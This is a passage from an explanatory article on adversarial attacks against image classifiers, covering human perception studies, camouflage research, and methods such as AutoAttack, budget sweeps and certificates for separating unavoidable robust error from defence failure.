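The rule for validity is lenient as well. Suppose an attack leaves a picture that could equally be a cat or a dog, and four raters each pick one at random. At least two will choose the original label 69% of the time, which is enough for the picture to count as valid. But three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and other people might recognise some of the 727.

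Despite these doubts, the test is informative about the best network. Of the images that network got wrong, 1,902 (72%) met the rule for validity, so somebody could still recognise most of the images it failed on.

Other researchers have found that changes within an attack budget can alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows attacks at 8/255 that make a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain. These are selected examples from a paper defending its own method, so they don't show how often this happens.

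*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) altered images of digits to change the label people would give them, then tested the images on 40 people. For 55 of 100 altered digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The budget limited how many pixels could change, not how much each pixel could change. A classifier that kept the old label on those 55 digits would count as robust, although most people would call its answers wrong.

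When a photograph contains several objects, its dataset label may name only one of them. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), an attack lowered a network's ImageNet accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, but people judged 22.01% of the network's labels for the attacked images to be relevant. Often the object the network named was in the picture, even though its answer was scored as wrong. A human test on such photographs has to distinguish images where the attack erased the labelled object from images where the label leaves out other objects.

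### Disagreement about clean images

Knowing how often people disagree about unattacked images helps to show how much of the human error comes from the attack. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected human judgements of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, a dataset they call CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people, dropped 14 who failed attention checks, and kept 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each image.

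*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used people's judgements to compute an uncertainty score for each image. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, which means people agreed about most of them. The images that trained networks got wrong tended to have higher scores, especially for more accurate networks. Some images are therefore difficult for both people and accurate networks.

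CIFAR-10H gives a direct estimate of the Bayes error if the share of people who choose each label is taken as that label's probability. Peterson and colleagues treat the shares this way, but the shares also reflect slips. Each participant sorted 200 images in about 15 minutes, less than five seconds per image. The estimate also depends on image size. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree about its tiny images, whereas people make too few mistakes on sharp photographs to measure easily.

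Disagreements among people are useful for training. Networks trained on the full spread of human answers were more accurate than networks trained on single labels, by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on a set of less familiar images. They also withstood attacks better.

CIFAR-10H provides human labels for the same 10,000 images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. Looking up the originals of the 727 invalid images would show how many were already ambiguous to people before the attack.

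### How people find and name camouflaged animals

CIFAR-10H doesn't record how faint the objects are. Experiments on camouflage do vary this, though without an attacker.

How easily people detect an object depends most directly on its contrast with its immediate surroundings. *Generalist camouflage can be more successful than microhabitat specialisation in natural environments* analysed a field experiment in which people looked for model hares. People were more likely to detect a hare the more its colour differed from the background. The colour of a narrow band around the hare predicted detection better than the colour of the whole scene, which supports measuring contrast at the object's edge.

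Texture also affects how well people find a target. In *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses*, people caught plain grey targets more often than camouflaged ones when the targets stood still. Whether the camouflage pattern's internal contrast was high or low made no measurable difference. In *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation*, how closely the crabs matched their background affected how long people took to find them, and colour, brightness and pattern each had an effect.

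Viewing time can matter as much as the picture. Sharman and colleagues found that, on matching backgrounds, people located animals with ordinary disruptive patches about as quickly as plain ones but took longer to identify them. These times were fractions of a second. In *GANmouflage* (2022), people had up to a minute to click on a hidden object, and took longer when its surface fitted the scene better.

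*Camouflaging moving objects* compared short and long displays of moving shapes. When the shapes matched the background, people correctly reported that no target was present 86.7% of the time in short displays and 97.5% in long ones. Practice may also help. In *Defeating Crypsis*, Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013) had people search for hidden targets over many trials because real predators meet the same kind of prey repeatedly and can learn to find it.

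A human accuracy figure therefore means little without the viewing time and the viewer's experience. Someone who misses a hare in a tenth of a second may easily name it in the same photograph when given another second. Viewing time also matters for adversarial attacks. According to earlier work reviewed by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on undefended networks fool people only when they have little time to look, while attacks on robust networks can fool them even with extra time. Errors that persist with extra time are much better evidence that the image has lost information needed to identify the object.

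### Where people and classifiers disagree

People are a good yardstick only if what is hard for them is also hard for a classifier. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, found a case where the conditions that are harder for people are easier for a classifier. They laid horizontal bars over photographs that were either black, the colour of the object, or the colour of the scene. Each of 165 people saw a barred picture for 0.15 seconds, then an intact one, and said whether the two objects were of the same class.

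People were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. The differences between the colours were small, and only the one between black and scene-coloured bars was statistically significant. Classic convolutional networks did worst on the black bars, while most transformers followed the human pattern. King and colleagues excluded people who scored below 75% overall, so the human figures are somewhat too high.

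In other tests, people do much better than models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply even at the easy level. The patterns were clearly visible, so the result provides little evidence about perturbations within a budget of 8/255, but it shows that models can fail on images in which people still easily recognise the object.

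The newest comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), tested robust classifiers directly. It used four ImageNet networks trained against attacks at 4/255, the best of which was 62.3% accurate under AutoAttack. For each pair of networks, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

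Each network agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. On every picture, one network gave one label and a second network gave the other, so any answer a person chose had to match exactly one of them. This design guaranteed that the four networks would average about 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

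Testing 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures gives a fairer figure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is not an estimate of defence failure, because the pictures were chosen to cause disagreement and are not perturbed photographs. But robust networks clearly still place the boundaries between classes differently from people.

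### What a human answer proves

When people fail on an attacked picture, it may still contain enough information to identify the object. The attack only had to make one network misclassify the picture, and it may have left differences that people overlook. For example, in the two-shape model with a contrast of 0.02, noise of 0.1, 900 differing pixels and a budget of 1/255, the best classifier is wrong only 3.4% of the time under attack. A person might see little but speckle, because the noise in each pixel is five times the contrast. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that people use only part of the range of detail that networks use.

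The obvious check is to look for attacked images that a network gets right and people get wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would recognise all 7,371 images their network had classified correctly, so they did not run this check.

Comparing human and model accuracy needs care, because an image can also be altered to help the model. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines large changes to an image that don't change a model's correct answer. The search for these changes uses that answer as its target, so it may add new evidence for the label to the image. If so, the model's success doesn't show that it found something in the original that people had missed.

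A confident human mistake is stronger evidence of a collision than an unsure answer is. If people take an attacked horse for a cat, the attacked picture may well be within 8/255 of an unaltered picture of a cat. The original horse and that cat would then collide, meaning that the same attacked picture could have come from either. But nobody has produced such cat pictures, and among the training images that Bhagoji and colleagues compared, no cat was anywhere near close enough to a horse to collide with it.

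A person's correct answer shows that an image can be labelled correctly, but not that a classifier could get every such image right. For example, people who call every grey smudge a hare would look perfectly robust in a test where all the smudges were hares. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the 90.46% human accuracy figure, which is that the attacks were aimed at the network. Attacks aimed at people would presumably fool them more often, so the figure is an optimistic estimate of human robustness and can't be compared directly with a proposed ceiling such as Zhang and Sun's 67.49%.

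People also know things that the training set does not contain. They have watched horses run and seen them from every side, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 small pictures of them. King and colleagues describe people filling in hidden parts of objects from general knowledge of how objects overlap. The classifier's shortfall still counts as a failure, because the unavoidable robust error doesn't depend on training. But if people succeed because they know more about horses, a better training method on the same pictures may not be enough to fix this. Broad knowledge didn't help GPT-4 much, since it recognised fewer of the attacked images than the human average on any reasonable reading of that average. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models might do considerably better.

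## How to tell an unavoidable error from a defence failure

When a classifier fails on faint objects under attack, its error rate alone doesn't show whether a better classifier would have succeeded. Researchers can prove that some error is unavoidable by finding images of different classes that the attack can make identical or, if the distribution is known well enough, by calculating that the minimum error is above zero. If a second classifier makes fewer mistakes on the same task under the same attack budget, some of the first one's error was avoidable.

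Both take a lot of work to obtain. Several easier measurements can show where to look or reveal that the error rate itself is wrong, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Group the test images by contrast

The first step is to measure the contrast *c* in every test image, using hand-drawn masks because automatic ones tend to miss hidden objects. One reasonable method is to average the colours in a narrow band on each side of the object's edge, then take the difference between the two averages in the colour channel where it is largest. An L∞ attacker has to remove the difference in all three channels, so the largest one determines the budget needed.

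The next step is to compare faint and conspicuous objects only within the same class and at similar sizes. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network tested by Tian and colleagues was 71.6% accurate on automobiles but only 25.3% on cats. If the conspicuous group were 70% automobiles and 30% cats, and the faint group the reverse, robust accuracy would be 58% in the first group and 39% in the second, even if contrast had no effect. For size, Liang and colleagues' object area ratio, the share of the picture that the object fills, is enough to sort images into bands.

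This sorting requires a large test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images for each network, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points. A contrast group with 100 of those images could have a standard error of 5 points.

If faint objects have lower robust accuracy than conspicuous ones in the same class and size band, contrast probably matters to this classifier. Unavoidable error and defence failure would both produce this result, so it doesn't favour either explanation. If accuracy is no lower for faint objects, the errors have some other cause. High error on conspicuous objects suggests a defence failure, although two species that stand out from the background can still differ only faintly from each other, as the white seabirds in the earlier example do.

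### Separate clean mistakes from attacked ones

An evaluation should report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, and robust accuracy among the images the classifier gets right without an attack for each group. The last figure is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The scores below are invented, and tests A and B are two possible results for the faint group.

| Group | Clean | Robust | Robust among clean-correct |
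|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous objects | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| Faint objects, test A | 70% | 42% | 60% |
| Faint objects, test B | 94% | 28% | 30% |

In test A, robust accuracy is 15 points lower for faint objects than for the others, but the attack overturns the same share of correct answers in both groups. The classifier makes more errors on faint objects even without an attack, so the next step is to estimate how much of its clean error is Bayes error.

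In test B, the attack does more damage to faint objects. The best classifier in the two-shape model shows this pattern, but so does the rule that relied on brighter scenery, and most of that rule's errors were avoidable. Test B therefore can't distinguish unavoidable errors from defence failures.

### Strengthen the attack

The next step is to check whether a weak attack has inflated the measured robust accuracy. Any additional errors under a stronger attack are defence failures.

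Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of projected gradient descent. They begin with a step size of twice the budget, halve it whenever progress stalls, and continue from the best perturbation found so far. One of them uses a variant of this loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

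Here $z_y$ is the network's output for the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest outputs. Multiplying every output by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, so extreme outputs no longer flatten the loss, but the formula needs at least three classes, and the variant in AutoAttack needs four. In a test with only hares and foxes, the attack can instead maximise the wrong class's output minus the correct class's output.

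AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients. It has less information than a gradient attack, so it should normally do worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it doing better as strong evidence of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

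Croce and Hein's results include a clear case of defence failure. The developers of one CIFAR-10 defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Accuracy was 40.0% and 32.3% under the two improved gradient attacks, and a third gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend several simple checks:

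- Doubling the number of attack steps should not find more mistakes.
- Random noise should succeed less often than the attack, even with 10,000 tries per image.
- A larger budget should always raise the success rate, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to guessing.
- An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.

They warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every item on their checklist, so evaluators also have to adapt the attack to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks adapted to 13 defences. Its authors read each defence's paper and code for reasons why the original attack might have failed, wrote a loss that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each attempt.

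An attack can also be tested on a network that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed the following test:

1. Take a test image and make many copies of it, some with small perturbations and some with perturbations that use the whole budget.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the two kinds of copy perfectly. Every copy that uses the whole budget is now a known adversarial example.
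3. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
4. Repeat this for many images, and compare the attack's success rate with that of random guessing within the budget.

Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of at least 95%, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One attack succeeded only 4% of the time, and its code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

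Passing the test does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound, because two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's answer instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes.

Recent work still treats robustness evaluation as unsettled. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews evidence that even TRADES, a standard variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings. It also describes how evaluations with flawed gradients and single trials inflated the scores of defences that clean images with a diffusion model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the RobustBench leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest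 accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

A weak attack can also distort comparisons between groups of images. Tian and colleagues strengthened an attack on one defence by rescaling the network's outputs. Measured robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer but only from 79.3% to 71.8% for automobiles, probably because the network was less confident about deer. If a network is also less confident about faint objects, a weak attack will make the effect of contrast look smaller than it is.

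When stronger attacks no longer cause new mistakes, the measured robust accuracy is more trustworthy, but this doesn't show how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

### Vary the budget

It also helps to measure the error at several budgets. In the two-shape model with 100 differing pixels, noise of 0.1 and a contrast of 0.08, the lowest possible error rises like this:

| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
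|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.07% | 0.8% | 5% | 19% | 47% | 50% |

If a network had a 20% error at a perturbation budget of 4/255, about 19 points of it would be due to defence failure, but at 8/255 almost all of the same error would be unavoidable. For photographs, the minimum possible error is unknown, but it cannot fall as the budget grows, so errors at very small budgets are the most likely to be avoidable.

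A sudden collapse in accuracy at a larger budget can come from a training failure as well as from the attacker crossing the threshold at which objects disappear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares fast forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, networks trained with R-FGSM were 43.17% accurate at 8/255 and 0% accurate at 12/255. Networks trained with FreeAT were 28.04% accurate at 12/255 and 0% accurate at 16/255. The usual cause is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the quick attack used in training but not a stronger one.

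FreeAT's result at 12/255 proves that much of R-FGSM's error there was avoidable. Even without that comparison, an accuracy of 0% proves some defence failure, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and a classifier that always answers "cat" is 10% accurate under any attack.

### Change the contrast of the same object

Grouping photographs by contrast can't control for every other difference between them. Editing the photographs can come closer. With a mask *m* and the average colour difference *d* between the object and its surroundings, the edited image is

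$$x_s = x+(s-1)\,d\,m .$$

Setting *s* = 1 leaves the picture unchanged, *s* = 0 removes the average difference, and *s* = 2 doubles it. The background and the object's size, shape and internal texture stay the same, as long as no value goes below 0 or above 255.

The edit also changes the object's colour, which may cause errors in a network that was never trained on grey hares. A control is to shift the colour of the whole picture by the same amount, which changes the hare's colour but not its contrast with the background. If the network fails on these pictures too, contrast is not the main reason.

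If robust accuracy improves with contrast and the control shows no such effect, faintness causes some of the errors, but those errors could still be either unavoidable or defence failures. If accuracy doesn't change with contrast, the network may be relying on the background or on texture inside the object.

Combining this experiment with different budgets gives a further clue. In the two-shape model, the best classifier's error depends only on *c* − 2ε, so two extra steps of contrast exactly offset one extra step of budget. Now suppose that a classifier gives the same weight to *k* useless pixels as to the *N* useful ones. Under attack, its average total for a hare is

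$$\frac{Nc}{2}-(N+k)\,\varepsilon ,$$

so each step of budget costs it 2(1 + *k*/*N*) steps of contrast. With as many useless pixels as useful ones, that is four steps instead of two.

On photographs, an exchange rate much higher than two would suggest that the attacker is exploiting pixels unrelated to the object's contrast, which is a sign of defence failure. A rate close to two is only weak evidence that the errors are unavoidable, because a classifier that uses just a quarter of the useful pixels also has a rate of two but makes more mistakes than necessary.

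### Train a better classifier

To test directly whether the error is avoidable, one can train a larger network on more images, especially of faint objects, and see whether it makes fewer errors on new images at the same perturbation budget. The attack on the new network has to be at least as thorough as the attack on the old one, because a defence that merely masks its gradients would otherwise look like an improvement.

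A certificate avoids this problem. Let *A* be the error that an attack finds in the old classifier *f*, and let *U* be the share of images on which a proof method cannot certify the new one. Apart from sampling error,

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-R^*_\varepsilon\;\ge\;A-U .$$

If *A* is 46% and *U* is 30%, at least 16 points of the old classifier's error were avoidable. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could only increase that figure. But *U* will often be larger than *A*, in which case the formula gives no useful bound. According to Carlini and colleagues, the best unproven defences often have far higher estimated robustness than any method can certify.

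An error may be avoidable even if attempts to improve the classifier fail, because the new network may share the old one's weaknesses or the training method may be the problem. An unavoidable error is more plausible if extra data and capacity keep helping with conspicuous objects but never with faint ones.

### Look for collisions

One can prove that some of the error is unavoidable by finding images of different classes within 2ε of each other. If one image is a hare, the other must be a real fox from the same distribution, not an attacked hare that the network labels a fox. If there is no such fox, a classifier could label the attacked picture a hare without misclassifying any fox.

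The number of collisions matters because a single colliding pair in a test set of 2,000 images forces only one mistake, an error rate of 0.05%. Dohmatob's matching algorithm links images within ε of each other, so it finds only the collisions available to an attacker with a budget of ε/2. To cover an attacker with a budget of ε, the cut-off should be 2ε.

Finding no collisions does not show that the error is avoidable. Dohmatob notes that the number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Making pairs by placing a hare and a fox on the same background avoids most of this problem, but this method can also miss unavoidable error, as the following example shows.

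### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose someone trains a network on the two-shape task at each of three contrasts and attacks it with a budget of 8/255. The shapes differ in 100 pixels, the noise is 0.1, and each test uses 1,000 new pictures. The network's scores are invented, but the lowest possible errors come from the formula for the model.

| Contrast *c* | Network's clean error | Network's error under attack | Lowest possible error under attack | Defence failure |
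|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 21% | 3% | 18 points |
| 0.08 | 2% | 46% | 19% | 27 points |
| 0.06 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

At a contrast of 0.08, the Bayes error is close to zero, the attack forces 19 points of error on even the best classifier, and the network's other 27 points of error are defence failure. The standard error is 1.6 points, so chance can't explain those 27 points. At 0.06, all of the error is unavoidable. This doesn't mean the network handles faint shapes better, since a program that always answers "hare" would do just as well.

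Most of the network's error at the two higher contrasts is avoidable, but none of its error at the lowest contrast is. Someone looking only at the network's errors might miss this difference and conclude that a single weakness gets steadily worse as the shapes fade.

The known minimum error also helps identify weak attacks. Suppose the first attack had measured an error of 38% at a contrast of 0.06. No classifier can have an error below 50% at this contrast, and 38% is more than seven standard errors below that limit, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples. Running this task before testing on photographs takes little compute and checks the whole procedure.

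Now suppose a second network, trained on more pictures, has errors of 5%, 22% and 50% under an equally strong attack. Without the formula, the result at 0.08 would show that about 24 of the first network's 46 points were avoidable, but not whether the other 22 were too. At 0.06, the second network does not improve on the first, which would be consistent with unavoidable error but would not prove it.

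At 0.06, every pair of pictures with identical noise collides, which provides the proof. At 0.08, the hare and the fox in each pair differ by 20.4 steps, and the attacker can remove only 16. No pair collides, so this method gives a lower bound of zero, although the true minimum is 19%. The method misses some hares and foxes with different noise that are closer together than the pairs with identical noise.

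### What to do about each kind of error

A defence failure calls for better training. If the network relies on misleading backgrounds, varying them may help more than adding similar photographs. If it does badly only on faint objects, it may need more examples of them. Better robustness may still reduce accuracy on clean images, and Carlini and colleagues point out that even a small loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm.

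Training can't remove unavoidable error, so reducing it requires changing the task, for example by adding a second sensor that the attacker can't affect. An infrared camera might show a warm hare clearly against cold snow, but it can help tell a hare from a fox only if the two look different in infrared.

Higher resolution increases the number of pixels in which the object differs from its background. As with a larger object, the extra pixels can help against an L∞ attacker only if the contrast is above 2ε. But a sharper picture may also reveal new details. A black ear tip that differs from the snow by 120 steps but covers a tenth of a pixel changes that pixel by only 12 steps, which the attacker can remove. If the pixels are small enough for the ear tip to fill one, that pixel differs by the full 120 steps.

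A smaller budget also lowers the minimum error, but unless something limits the attacker to that budget, it makes the test easier without making the system safer.

The classifier could also refuse to answer when its confidence is low. In the two-shape model at a contrast of 0.06, the best clean rule's total for a clean hare averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack at 8/255 lowers the average to about −0.14. The table shows the results when the classifier refuses if the total is within *t* of zero and otherwise answers by the total's sign, as before.

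| *t* | Wrong answers under attack | Refusals under attack | Refusals on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19% | 68% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 95% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.2% | over 99% | 50% |

Letting the system refuse to answer replaces most wrong answers with refusals, but it doesn't restore the information the attacker removed. It is useful when the system can take another photograph or ask a person, and much less useful when the attacker would be satisfied with no answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off between wrong answers and refusals over the full range of thresholds instead of reporting one favourable threshold.

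If a defence can refuse to classify an image, the attack used to test it must target the refusal rule as well as the label. Zimmermann and colleagues examined a defence that used a detector to reject suspicious images. Its reported robust accuracy was 99%, but the original attack had ignored the detector. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.
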